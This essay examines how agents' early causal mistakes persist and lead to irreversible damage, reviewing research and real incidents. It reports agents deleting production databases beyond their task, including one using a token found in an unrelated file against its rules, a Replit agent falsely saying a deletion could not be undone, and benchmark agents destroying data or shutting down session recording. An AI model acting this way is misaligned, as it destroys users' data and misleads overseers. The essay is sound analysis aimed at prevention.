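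*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) has the same problem. It found that a model is more likely to get an item right if it got more of the earlier items right. The pattern held in most tasks, with and without step-by-step prompting, and for both reasoning and ordinary models, though it was weaker when models wrote code. But this does not show that early mistakes cause later ones, because a model will get both early and late items wrong if the whole list is hard for it.

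There is some evidence that earlier mistakes cause later ones. In Rahman and colleagues' study, language-model judges classified each mistake as either fresh or a consequence of an earlier one. The share of fresh mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third. However, the judges agreed only moderately (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), and they were inferring causes from a written record, a task that models often get wrong. Experiments that deliberately insert errors test causation more directly.

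### Short bad spells and rare recovery

Agents failed to solve the task in most of the runs with a mistake, even though a bad spell lasts only about two steps. The mismatch arises largely because the annotators judged steps without hindsight, so a step can count as right even if it relies on a false premise.

Suppose the shop's agent wrongly decides that the feature is slowing the service. It then looks up how to remove the feature, removes it, checks that the pages still load and writes a report. An annotator might mark the decision as wrong and every later step as right, which would record an error lasting only one step even though the agent holds the false belief until the end of the run.

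In the published benchmark's runs with a mistake, the first mistake came on average at about step 18 of 28 in software repair and step 12 of 35 in computer use. A false belief that began there and persisted would last about 10 more steps in software repair or 22 in computer use, several times as long as an average bad spell. Wang and colleagues, who traced faults and not just wrong steps, also found long gaps between the start of a fault and the visible failure.

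Persistent false beliefs are not the only explanation. Dividing the number of wrong steps by the average length of a bad spell gives about 1.7 separate bad spells per flawed run in software repair and 3.2 in computer use, so an agent may recover and then go wrong again. It may also run out of steps, or do something during a bad spell that it can't undo.

For silent causal errors, the second meaning of compounding is at least as important as the third, because one false judgment is enough to spoil a run even if the agent makes no further mistakes.

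### Effects multiply along a causal chain

An agent's plan often depends on a chain of causes. Suppose the shop's agent expects that removing the feature will reduce the load on the database, that a lower load will make pages faster, and that faster pages will bring in more orders. It estimates that:

- removing the feature saves 20 database queries per second
- each query per second saved makes pages 5 milliseconds faster
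- each millisecond saved brings in 0.02 more orders per hour

If these effects are linear, they multiply, and the plan should bring in 20 × 5 × 0.02 = 2 more orders per hour. The table shows what happens if the agent is wrong about one or more links:

| Mistake in the plan | Calculation | Extra orders per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 × 5 × 0.02 | 2.0 |
| Every link is 10% weaker than expected | 18 × 4.5 × 0.018 | 1.5 |
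| One link is half as strong as expected | 10 × 5 × 0.02 | 1.0 |
| One link does not exist | 0 × 5 × 0.02 | 0 |

Errors in the size of an effect reduce the benefit, but a single spurious link removes it completely. For example, another computer might work out the suggestions overnight, so removing the feature would save no queries. The agent would still be right that a lower load makes pages faster and that faster pages bring in orders, so someone who checked those two links would find nothing wrong, even though the plan would achieve nothing.

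The third premise of the product argument often fails for steps, but it holds for the links of a simple chain. If each of five links independently has a 90% chance of being real, the plan has a 59% chance of having any effect. Adding routine steps to the run doesn't change this chance, but adding links lowers it.

Most real systems have more than one path from an action to its result. Song and Cai use the general rule for linear systems, which multiplies the links on each path and adds the products to get the total effect. If removing the feature also made pages 10 milliseconds faster by making them smaller, the plan would still bring in 0.2 orders per hour. The paths can also have opposite effects, so that a mistake about one partly cancels a mistake about another.

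An error early in the chain may grow or shrink as it passes through later links. If each of three links passes on half of the error, an eighth of it reaches the end. If each link multiplies the error by 1.5, it ends up about 3.4 times as large. In a feedback loop, the error returns on each pass and the effects add up. If the loop passes on 90% of the error each time, the total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, or 10 times the original. If the loop passes on 100% or more, the total grows without limit. Song and Cai prove a version of this for systems with many parts.

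In nonlinear systems, average effects along a causal chain may not multiply. If pages are already fast enough for every customer, speeding them up won't bring in more orders, even though slowing them down would drive customers away. So every link in the chain can hold under some conditions without the action affecting the result.

### Tests with longer causal chains

A related rule holds for the *probability of necessity and sufficiency*, the chance that an effect would occur if its cause were present but not if the cause were absent. Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* that these probabilities multiply along a chain, even if the effects are not linear. The proof assumes that there is no hidden confounding and that the cause never prevents the effect. Five links with a probability of 0.8 each give an overall probability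 of about 0.33, so a chain of fairly strong links can be weak overall.

Maasch and colleagues tested whether language models respect this rule, using a word problem in which children at a party are happy if they get at least seven candies or if certain other children are happy. The models answered yes-or-no questions about who would be happy, some of which began with "suppose that Xinyu is happy regardless". The researchers used the answers to estimate the probability for single parts of the chain and for the whole chain. They made 1,000 estimates of each quantity and considered a model's reasoning valid if at least 90% of the estimates were within 10% of the true value.

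Only OpenAI's o1 passed for the whole chain. None of the other six models' estimates for the whole chain were within 10% of the true value. GPT-4o did much better on the parts when its prompt included worked examples, and multiplying its answers for the parts usually gave the right result for the whole. But it still failed on questions about the two ends of the chain. In some answers it followed the chain only partway.

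Errors generally increased with the number of variables between cause and effect, except for o1. Maasch and colleagues suggest that errors may propagate along the chain, but longer chains also require more reasoning of every kind, so the increase could equally be an example of the first meaning of compounding. The study used a single toy problem that stated all the rules, and o1, a 2024 model, had already solved it. The study is therefore poor evidence about the best models of 2026, whose main difficulty is finding which links exist.

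Song and Cai varied the depth of a chain directly, in a simulated system with hidden confounding. They compared a predictor that had learned only from observed records with one that knew the true causal structure. The second one's error stayed at 0.040 throughout. The table shows how much larger the first one's mean squared error was:

| Depth of the chain | Extra error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.392 |
| 2 | 3.234 |
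| 3 | 3.407 |
| 4 | 4.115 |
| 6 | 3.314 |
| 8 | 4.239 |

This is only weak evidence that errors grow with depth, although Song and Cai interpret it as support for that idea. Most of the extra error was already present at depth 1. Compared with depth 1, it was 25% larger at depth 8 but smaller at depth 6. The rank correlation between depth and extra error is 0.543, and about 15% of random orderings of six numbers would produce one at least that high.

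Predicting further ahead made a clearer difference in another simulation, where the extra error rose from 1.259 at the shortest horizon to 4.764 at the longest. Both simulations tested numerical predictors rather than language models, so they show how a confounded prediction can behave in a chain, but not how often an agent's reasoning goes wrong this way.

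## Why later steps keep an earlier mistake

Wrong steps come in clusters, but hard tasks alone could produce the clusters. To find out whether one mistake causes the next, researchers have to hold the task constant and change only the mistake.

### Hard tasks and failed runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how misleading task difficulty can be. An agent attempted two repair tasks in Django, a toolkit for building websites, ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other only once. Without examining any of the runs, a predictor could give every attempt at the first task a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk.

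A common score for such predictors is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen successful one, with ties counting as half. The predictor's score is high across all 20 runs, at 0.90, but falls to 0.50 among attempts at the same task, which is the same as guessing.

The pattern holds across about 80,000 runs of software repair. A predictor that knew only how often each model failed at each task scored 0.945 overall. Predictors that read the run itself scored only 0.517 after two turns and 0.653 after 20 when they had to compare attempts by the same model at the same task. In a second collection of runs, from a stronger model, they did no better than chance for the first 20 turns.

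Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues predicted whether whole runs fail, so their figures can't be used to measure how much of the clustering of wrong steps comes from difficulty. They show that difficulty alone can produce a very strong pattern. Early mistakes could still be harmful despite the weak early signal, because the predictors relied mostly on surface features such as message length, word frequencies and repetition, and a false belief about a banner need not change any of these.

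Comparing attempts at the same task removes task difficulty as a confounder, but others remain. For example, an agent may start with an awkward approach that causes both an early mistake and a late one.

### Inserting an error

In an insertion experiment, a researcher takes a model's unfinished work, makes an earlier step wrong, lets the model continue, and compares the result with what the model does when that step is right. This estimates P(later step wrong | do(earlier step wrong)), whereas clustering measures P(later step wrong | earlier step wrong).

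*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) starts a model's reasoning with an unhelpful thought, leaves the reasoning open so the model can change course, and compares the model's accuracy with and without the thought. A model that always recovered would lose no accuracy.

The observational results in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* could not separate the effect of earlier errors from that of hard lists, but the paper also includes an experiment in which the researchers varied how much of a model's earlier output was correct. More errors in the earlier output led to more errors later. Longer output also led to more errors, even when the share of correct items was held constant. The correctness of the whole answer so far mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten items.

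The drawback of inserting a mistake is that the researcher writes it. It may be less plausible to the model than the model's own mistakes, and so easier for the model to correct.

### Self-conditioning

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses insertion to study a task that requires no planning. The prompt assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. On every turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

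Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake left in the total couldn't by itself lower the accuracy of later turns. Accuracy per turn still fell as the runs went on.

The model's accuracy could have fallen because the context was getting longer or because it contained more and more errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Any loss of accuracy after an error-free history must come from length. If accuracy falls further as the share of errors rises, the errors also reduce accuracy.

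Accuracy fell both as the history grew longer and as more of it was wrong. Length affected larger models much less, and some with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. This is *self-conditioning*, a model's tendency to make more errors when its context contains its own earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that it comes from the same ability that lets a model pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, so a model with many mistakes in its history tends to continue that pattern.

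Thinking before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained to do so. Their accuracy at turn 100 was stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, not a likely continuation of the text. Another is that the models' reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, so they may have ignored the errors. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect, although this test was less reliable because the researchers had to write the earlier reasoning artificially.

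Sinha and colleagues also told models to check their previous total on every turn and recalculate it from the beginning if necessary. This helped the Gemma 3 models at first, but the checking filled their context, and their accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved. They often failed at the check, sometimes by making arithmetic errors in the recalculation. Checking a long sum is also a long task, so it can fail for the same reasons.

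Deleting old turns from the context worked better. It suits this task because the model needs only the latest total and the new word. *LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles, found that giving a model isolated steps made it more reliable than merely shortening its context did. But a model that sees only one step lacks the information to notice an earlier error, so *LEAD*'s method also has the model work a few steps ahead and combines the overlapping predictions.

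Long chains can stay correct. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026), a model computed MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that depended on each other. Sampling the basic operations several times and taking the most common result made the run reliable. This stops many errors before they enter the history.

Similar effects occur outside running sums. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts into the context of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the new attempts tended to contain errors with a similar structure to the old ones. Some of the effect remained even when models received outside feedback or correctly recognized that the earlier attempts were wrong.

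### A wrong value that stays

Self-conditioning produces new errors, but a single old error can also persist. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-8B without thinking, process a long list of records and number each one. Under normal conditions, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then edited one of the model's own lines about 100 steps into each of 20 runs, raising its record number by ten. In every run, the model continued counting from the wrong number.

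Every later step added one to the number before it, so each step would count as correct under the rule Sinha and colleagues used. Similarly, an agent can take sensible steps after a wrong diagnosis.

When Serval placed a reminder of the last correct number before every later record, the model returned to the right count within two steps in all 20 runs. To test whether one reminder would be enough, Serval ran another experiment that disrupted the counting with irrelevant text before each record and gave a single reminder after the first numbering error. Of the 15 runs with an error, five never returned to the correct number, four recovered and stayed correct to the end, and four recovered for a while and then went wrong again. The other two recovered only briefly or ended too soon to judge.

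None of the 20 runs had a numbering error when the irrelevant text stayed the same but a reminder came before every record. Neutral text of the same length did not help, so the added length did not cause the improvement. But the reminders came from a program that always had the right number, and an agent that has misjudged a cause usually has no such source. The experiments also used a single small model, and the task required it to keep a running count, so it was partly following instructions when it carried the wrong number forward.

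### Early errors and late errors

Three insertion studies disagree about whether an error does more harm when it comes early, which would seem natural because more steps then depend on it. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) stresses the importance of the first step. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) finds that late errors are worse. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) finds that early errors do somewhat more harm, but that task difficulty matters most.

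| Study | Questions | Inserted error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Competition mathematics | A nearly complete solution with a wrong result, placed at the start | Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% in one model and from 71.4% to 37.0% in another |
| Zhang and colleagues | School mathematics, solutions with four steps | A wrong number in step 2, 3 or 4 | Accuracy fell by 15, 30 or 52 percentage points |
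| Jia and Mu | School mathematics, general knowledge and hard reasoning | A wrong step 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through | 33.5%, 27.4% or 22.5% of final answers were wrong |

Liao and colleagues made their altered "first step" from a model's finished, correct explanation. They removed the sentences that announced the answer, changed the remaining mentions of the answer by 1 or 10, and put this text at the beginning of the reasoning. Unlike an ordinary first step, it reads like a nearly finished solution. They did not try the same text at later positions, so the experiment can't show that early errors are worse than late ones. On a separate benchmark of faulty first steps, the performance of eight models dropped by at most 11.4%.

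Zhang and colleagues report the largest drop in accuracy, 52 points, for errors in step 4, the last step. An error in the last step of a calculation usually changes the answer directly, and no later step is left to correct it, so we can learn little from this drop about why later steps keep a mistake. The drops for errors in steps 3 and 2, which were 30 and 15 points, are more informative. Suppose that each later step has a chance c of correcting the error, so that a share (1 − c)ᵐ of the damage survives m later steps. If c is 0.47, errors in steps 4, 3 and 2 should lower accuracy by 52, 27 and 15 points, close to the reported drops.

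However, the paper's appendix reports drops of 60, 60 and 62 points for wrong numbers in steps 2, 3 and 4. This would mean that an error's position hardly matters, so the evidence for late errors is shaky.

Jia and Mu took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, inserting a wrong number led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics and 64.5% on harder arithmetic with many operations. This difference of about 61 percentage points is far larger than the 11-point difference between early and late positions. They also calculate that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the explained variation, but this calculation compares difficulty with the type of inserted error and leaves out position.

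On the easy problems, the model usually ignored the wrong step, presumably because it could work out the answer without the written reasoning. On hard problems it relied on the written steps, including the wrong one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained for reasoning, was much less likely to follow the inserted errors. On the hard reasoning questions it gave a wrong answer in 16.8% of cases, compared with 40.9% for Gemma and 65.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

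These figures overstate some of the differences between question sets. When people checked a random sample of Gemma's answers, an inserted error had led to a wrong answer in 24% of cases on the hard reasoning questions. The automatic labels gave 44% for the same sample, largely because the grading had marked some correct answers as wrong. The arithmetic result is probably more accurate, since a program can compare numbers reliably.

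When more steps remain after an error, a model has more chances to notice it but also to build on it. The extra chances to notice it should help more when the model could have solved the problem anyway, as Qwen2.5-7B usually could with the school mathematics that Zhang and colleagues used. On harder questions, a model may have little chance of noticing an early error. A late error may do less harm there because the context already contains most of a correct argument.

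Jia and Mu found more wrong answers when more steps remained, from 19.7% with one or two steps left to 41.0% with nine or more. But only long solutions can have nine steps left, and long solutions tend to come from hard problems, so difficulty is a confounder here too. Among cases with three or four steps left, errors in the middle of a solution did less harm than earlier or later errors.

### Early commitment in planning

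An agent's environment can also preserve an early mistake. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that answer questions by moving through a network of linked facts. The agents had complete information about where each move led. Some first moves were *myopic traps*, which scored well immediately but led to a part of the network without a good answer.

Agents that chose one step at a time often fell into the traps. So did agents that used *beam search*, which keeps several promising paths open, because it ranked the paths by the same immediate scores. Agents that simulated a few moves ahead avoided most of the traps. When the researchers forced the first move, all the strategies performed about equally well after a correct move and failed after a trap.

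Because the researchers set the first move themselves, the results are good evidence that it caused the failures. But when even the agents that looked ahead fail after a trap, the trap may make recovery impossible. After ordinary mistakes, these agents often recovered, while the others rarely did. The default model in these experiments was Llama 3.1 8B, which is fairly old.

The paper also proves that choosing by immediate scores can be arbitrarily bad. If an agent scores action A higher than action B, one can always construct an environment in which A leads to no reward and B leads to a reward of any size. This worst-case result doesn't show how often such environments occur.

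Looking ahead works in the network because the agent knows exactly what each move will do. The agent in the shop had also looked ahead, but it relied on a wrong causal judgment. Simulating more steps with the same judgment would have made its forecast more detailed but still wrong.

### Rescuing a failed trace

In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a small model's solutions to competition mathematics problems. A stronger model, with human checks, marked the passages that introduced an error. The researchers then had the small model continue several times from the last valid passage before the error. In more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one new continuation reached the correct answer.

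In those cases the model could solve the problem from that point but had taken a wrong turn. However, Zhu and colleagues restarted before the error, so the result doesn't show that a model can recover once the error is in its context. The share also depends on the number of attempts, since more attempts make at least one success more likely.

More than 85% of the errors began in the first 30% of a trace, but this measure exaggerates how early they happened. Failed traces became much longer after the error, with many passages that were coherent but built on the false premise. If an error occurs at passage 30 of a solution that would normally take 50, it comes 60% of the way through. If the model continues to passage 150, the same error comes 20% of the way through.

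Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, kept the first three quarters of each reasoning trace and had the model write the last quarter again. On a set of difficult science problems, GPT-OSS-120B repeated its answer 66.0% of the time when it had been correct, but only 22.3% when it had been wrong. They averaged these rates over problems the model sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so difficulty can't easily explain the gap. The model repeated correct answers more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark they tested.

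Many wrong answers were therefore not yet settled three quarters of the way through the trace. Some traces probably already contained the decisive mistake by then, but others may have gone wrong only in the last quarter. A changed answer can also be wrong. On an easier set of mathematics problems, the same model repeated its wrong answers 61.7% of the time.

### From sums and puzzles to causes

A wrong total and a wrong causal judgment can persist in much the same way, but correcting them takes different information. In the running sum, the words and their numbers remain in the context, so a model can still find the right total if it ignores its earlier answers. The bakery assistant would probably have blamed the banner again if it had reread the order log, whereas the shop's agent at least had the traffic data.

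Self-conditioning is also an imperfect comparison because it depends on the share of errors in the history, and one false causal judgment among dozens of sound steps leaves that share low. Serval's altered record number is a closer comparison because it was a single false entry that later steps used correctly.

If, as the results on difficulty suggest, models follow a wrong step mainly when they can't find the answer without it, causal errors should be among the more persistent ones, because even the best models often fail to find a cause by investigation. A model's own causal error probably also fits the evidence in its context better than one a researcher inserted. But most of the insertion studies used models with fewer than ten billion parameters, and models trained to reason resisted inserted errors better.

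Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and looked for cases that resembled self-conditioning. They estimate that these made up about 20% of failures on general research questions, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. One category was causal misattribution, in which an agent notices a failure but blames the wrong cause because of its own earlier output, and then plans around that cause. The estimates come from reading failed runs, so they can't establish that the earlier output was responsible.

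*Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026) comes closer to causal judgment because it inserted errors into reasoning about patients. Rearranging the chain of reasoning did more damage than changing individual facts. Chains often found the right direction or went wrong at the second step, but corrupting the end of a chain also sharply lowered its quality score. The paper suggests this may be partly because evaluators give more weight to what they read last.

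The researchers could test this more directly by running the shop's agent many times on the same records, with the sentence "the feature is slowing the service" already in its notes in half of the runs. They could then compare how often the agent splits the hours by traffic with and without that sentence.

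## When the mistake surfaces after the damage is permanent

The agent in the shop wrongly judged that the suggestion feature was slowing the service, so it removed the feature and deleted the customer data the feature had stored. Staff could restore the feature in an afternoon, but nobody could recover the data. The next busy day would show that the feature had not been slowing the service, but by then the data was already gone.

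### Error, commitment and discovery

An *irreversible action* is one whose effects nobody can undo with an acceptable amount of money or effort. This depends partly on who has to undo them, since a week spent retyping lost records may be acceptable to a large company but ruin a small one. It also depends on when they try, because undoing an action usually gets harder as copies expire and other people act on the result.

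Three moments decide whether a mistake does lasting damage:

- *Error*: the agent adopts the false judgment.
- *Commitment*: undoing the effects becomes too expensive. If C(t) is the cost of undoing them at time t and A is the most that anyone would pay, this is the first moment at which C(t) exceeds A.
- *Discovery*: someone who can respond learns of the mistake.

A silent error does permanent harm only if commitment comes before discovery, or so soon afterwards that nobody has time to respond.

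The damage from an action can become permanent well after the action itself. Suppose an agent deletes a file, and the company keeps nightly backups for 30 days. Any changes made since the last backup are lost at once, but the rest of the file can be restored in minutes until day 30. Someone who first notices the file is missing on day 40 can't recover it.

A message usually can't be taken back once it is sent. Wang and colleagues contrast this with a test database, which someone can reset. The sender can still *compensate*, which means taking a new action to offset the old one. A corrected invoice compensates fairly well for a wrong one, but an apology does little about a leaked password.

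It is harder to say when the damage from a false scientific finding becomes permanent. Rahman and colleagues warn that a false result from an AI system could enter the literature as a genuine discovery, since it produces no error message. Withdrawing the paper takes about the same effort at any time. But if three studies build on the finding, and three more build on each of those, 12 studies need rechecking after two rounds and 39 after three. The work grows gradually, and people will disagree about when it became too much.

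Reversing an action may also leave some of the harm in place. The bakery's owner could put the banner back up in a minute, but any cake orders it would have brought in during the holiday are gone.

### A race between recovery and permanent failure

In a simple model by Wang and colleagues, a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run recovers with probability r, fails irreversibly with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. A contaminated run therefore recovers before it fails with probability r / (r + b).

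With q at 3%, the model gives these chances that a run has not failed irreversibly after 100 steps:

| | No recovery (r = 0) | Recovery at 25% of steps (r = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent failure at 5% of steps (b = 0.05) | 11% | 64% |
| Permanent failure at 2.5% of steps (b = 0.025) | 24% | 79% |

Wang and colleagues chose the values in the upper row to illustrate why recovery matters, and the lower row shows the results when failure comes half as quickly. Slower failure helps in both columns, but without recovery it only postpones the loss, because every contaminated run eventually fails.

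For a silent causal error, r is likely to be small. The model is also too smooth, because real agents commit through particular actions, such as a deletion, and may do so one step after the error.

### Unsafe actions in finished runs

Rahman and colleagues searched all their runs for unsafe actions, including the successful ones. They used a keyword scan to find candidates, then had a language model judge each one after reading the whole trajectory. The model flagged 65 actions as unsafe. None was necessary for the task, 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk. The most common types were overwriting files (19), deleting data (17) and destroying databases (13).

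Many of these mistakes happened late in long runs, when the agent was running low on context and cleared files or freed resources to keep going. One agent deleted the packages installed in its own environment. Another shut down the process recording its session, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved.

Fifty-four percent of the unsafe actions came at steps that the annotators had marked as correct. This can happen because the labels concern progress on the task, and an agent can destroy someone's data without making its own task any harder.

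Rahman and colleagues also report that a keyword scan alone would have missed 77% of the actions. This is hard to reconcile with their description of the method, in which a keyword scan supplied the candidates. Presumably the judge added actions it found while reading, or the two scans used different word lists. Either way, a keyword scan could plausibly miss many actions, because a command that overwrites a file may contain no alarming word.

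The number of affected runs is uncertain. Between three and 14 of the 1,151 solved runs (0.3% to 1.2%) included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them. A trajectory also doesn't show whether someone kept a copy elsewhere. About three quarters of the runs took place in sandboxed terminals, so the audit is better evidence of what agents will do than of how much real data people have lost.

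### The full disk

In one of these runs, an agent had to build a software project and received the message "No space left on device". To make room, it cleared the largest directory it could find. The build went ahead, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. But the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and clearing it destroyed weeks of computation.

The agent was right that deleting the directory would free space, but it misjudged the deletion's other effects because it assumed nobody needed the directory. The directory's size was no evidence for that assumption, since an experiment that has run for weeks is quite likely to be the largest thing on a disk.

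The error became irreversible almost immediately. A successful build could not show the loss, so no one would discover it until they looked for the experiment or read the trajectory.

### Three incidents outside the laboratory

Many people have reported that an agent destroyed their data, but few of the reports establish what the agent expected to happen. The three incidents below all include evidence of a false causal belief, though the evidence is much stronger in some than in others.

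In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the database of an online course platform, which held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboards. He describes the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure. Terraform lists everything it manages in a *state file*, and the command "terraform destroy" deletes everything on that list.

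Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one, so Terraform found no record of the existing infrastructure and began building it again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over the old state file so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the old file, which replaced the current one.

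The agent then said it would use "terraform destroy", because Terraform had created the resources and removing them the same way would be cleaner. Grigorev found the reasoning logical and did not stop the agent. The agent expected to remove only the duplicates, but the command removed the course platform's database, network and servers. The evidence for the agent's false belief is good because it gave its reasoning before it acted.

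The general rule was also correct, since Terraform does remove what is in its state file. With the previous state file in place, the command would probably have deleted only the duplicates. Copying the proper state file across looked like part of the repair, but it made the command dangerous. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, but that mistake explains only why there were duplicates to delete.

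In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the programming tool Cursor deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental companies. Customers relied on that database. The company's founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent had been doing a routine task in *staging*, a separate copy of the system for testing. According to Crane, it tried to fix a mismatch in its login credentials by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider, which it did with a single request using an access token it found in an unrelated file.

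When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. That is a false belief about the effect of an intervention. However, the belief is known only from the agent's later account, and a model can give a plausible reason for an action even if that reason played no part in it. The belief does fit what the agent was doing at the time.

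In July 2025, the product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, an agent that works through typed commands, to move the contents of a folder into a new one. According to the AI Incident Database, the command to create the new folder failed, but the agent went on to move the files as if the folder existed. Because there was no folder, each move renamed a file to the folder's intended name and overwrote the file moved before it, so only the last file remained.

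Slashdot quotes the agent's later statement that the command "likely failed silently", which is also a reconstruction. The sequence of commands is better evidence, because moving files into a folder makes little sense unless the folder exists.

### Losses that turned out to be recoverable

Only Gupta's loss seems to have been permanent. After about 24 hours, AWS, Amazon's cloud service, restored Grigorev's database from a snapshot that he could not see in his own account. Railway also recovered PocketOS's data, Abdelwahab reports on the company's behalf in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

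Neither owner could tell at the time whether the damage was already permanent. Grigorev began planning in case the data was gone for good. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane was still waiting to hear whether recovery was possible. He had gone back to a three-month-old backup and was helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had made newer backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

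An agent can also be wrong about whether a loss is permanent. In another well-known case from July 2025, an agent from the programming service Replit deleted entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database during a change freeze. There is no good evidence of what the agent expected the deletion to do, so the case can't count as a causal error. But the agent then told Lemkin that restoring an earlier version would not work. According to Lemkin's posts, reproduced by LatestLY, it did work. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the claim or not known about the recovery options.

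Vanlightly, an engineer who discusses the case in an essay, calls it lucky that Lemkin ignored the advice. If Lemkin had accepted it, he might have let a recoverable loss become permanent.

In the Grigorev and Crane cases, the mistake surfaced within minutes or hours because a website stopped working. Such conspicuous failures are probably overrepresented among published incidents, since nobody can write about a table that an agent corrupted until someone notices the corruption.

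### Backups

A backup delays the point at which an action becomes permanent, even if nobody knows which of the agent's beliefs is false. It only helps if it survives the same action. Railway kept its customers' volume backups in the volume itself, and Grigorev's automatic snapshots disappeared along with his database. AWS told him that the request was explicitly to delete everything.

He now keeps backups outside Terraform's control and tests one every day. An automatic job creates a new database from the latest nightly backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and runs a simple query to confirm that the data is readable. Many backups fail the first time somebody tries to restore from them.

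The test would not detect wrong values. If an agent changes every customer's discount from 5% to 50%, the database still opens and contains the right number of rows. The nightly job then copies the mistake, and once the last backup from before the change expires, no correct copy remains. A backup also lacks any work done after it ran. Grigorev's backup ran at 2 a.m. and the deletion came at about 11 p.m., so the latest backup was about 21 hours old.

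### Dry runs and delays

Terraform's "plan" is a *dry run*, which lists what a command would do without doing it. Grigorev had noticed the duplicates earlier from a list of unexpected resources, and a similar list before "terraform destroy" would have included the course database. Nobody reviewed one because the command ran with automatic approval.

A dry run shows only direct effects. In the shop, it would have listed the feature and the stored data, as the agent intended, but not that the service would be as slow as before. The situation can also change between the dry run and the real command, as it did when the state file changed. Wang and colleagues describe the same gap in software releases, where a team tests one version and then releases the next.

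A *delay* postpones an action or keeps it reversible for a while. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours, but the agent used the API, which deleted them immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to the API and to backups. A delay protects only against actions taken through the interfaces it covers, and agents often use different interfaces from people.

A delay also has to last longer than it takes to discover the mistake. A 48-hour delay would have given the shop time to see the next busy day and recover its customer data, but it would hardly help with a false finding in a research report. Making an action reversible can also defeat its purpose. The agent with the full disk would have freed no space by moving the experiment to a recycle bin on the same disk.

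The agent can often split an action so that the reversible part comes first. The shop's agent could have switched the feature off, left the stored data alone for a week, and deleted it only if the slow hours had stopped.

### Approval

Requiring approval lets a person check an action before the agent takes it. After his loss, Grigorev withdrew the agent's permission to run commands, and he now reviews every plan and carries out every deletion himself. The same restrictions would have stopped the agent at PocketOS, since nobody had asked it to delete anything.

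Human approval is a weaker safeguard when the person shares the agent's belief. Grigorev watched the agent propose "terraform destroy" and saw no reason to object. The shop's owner, shown a drop from 39.1% to 15.7%, would probably have approved the removal too. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which 36 people oversaw a programming agent and felt confident while missing silent defects. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that could reveal a specific fault.

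An instruction to ask first also needs a mechanism that enforces it. The agent at PocketOS had rules against destructive commands in its prompt, and afterwards it listed them among the rules it had broken. Crane argues that deletions should require a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as a reply to a text message, and that access tokens should permit only the operations they were made for. Abdelwahab replies that Railway already offered narrower tokens, but admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it full access.

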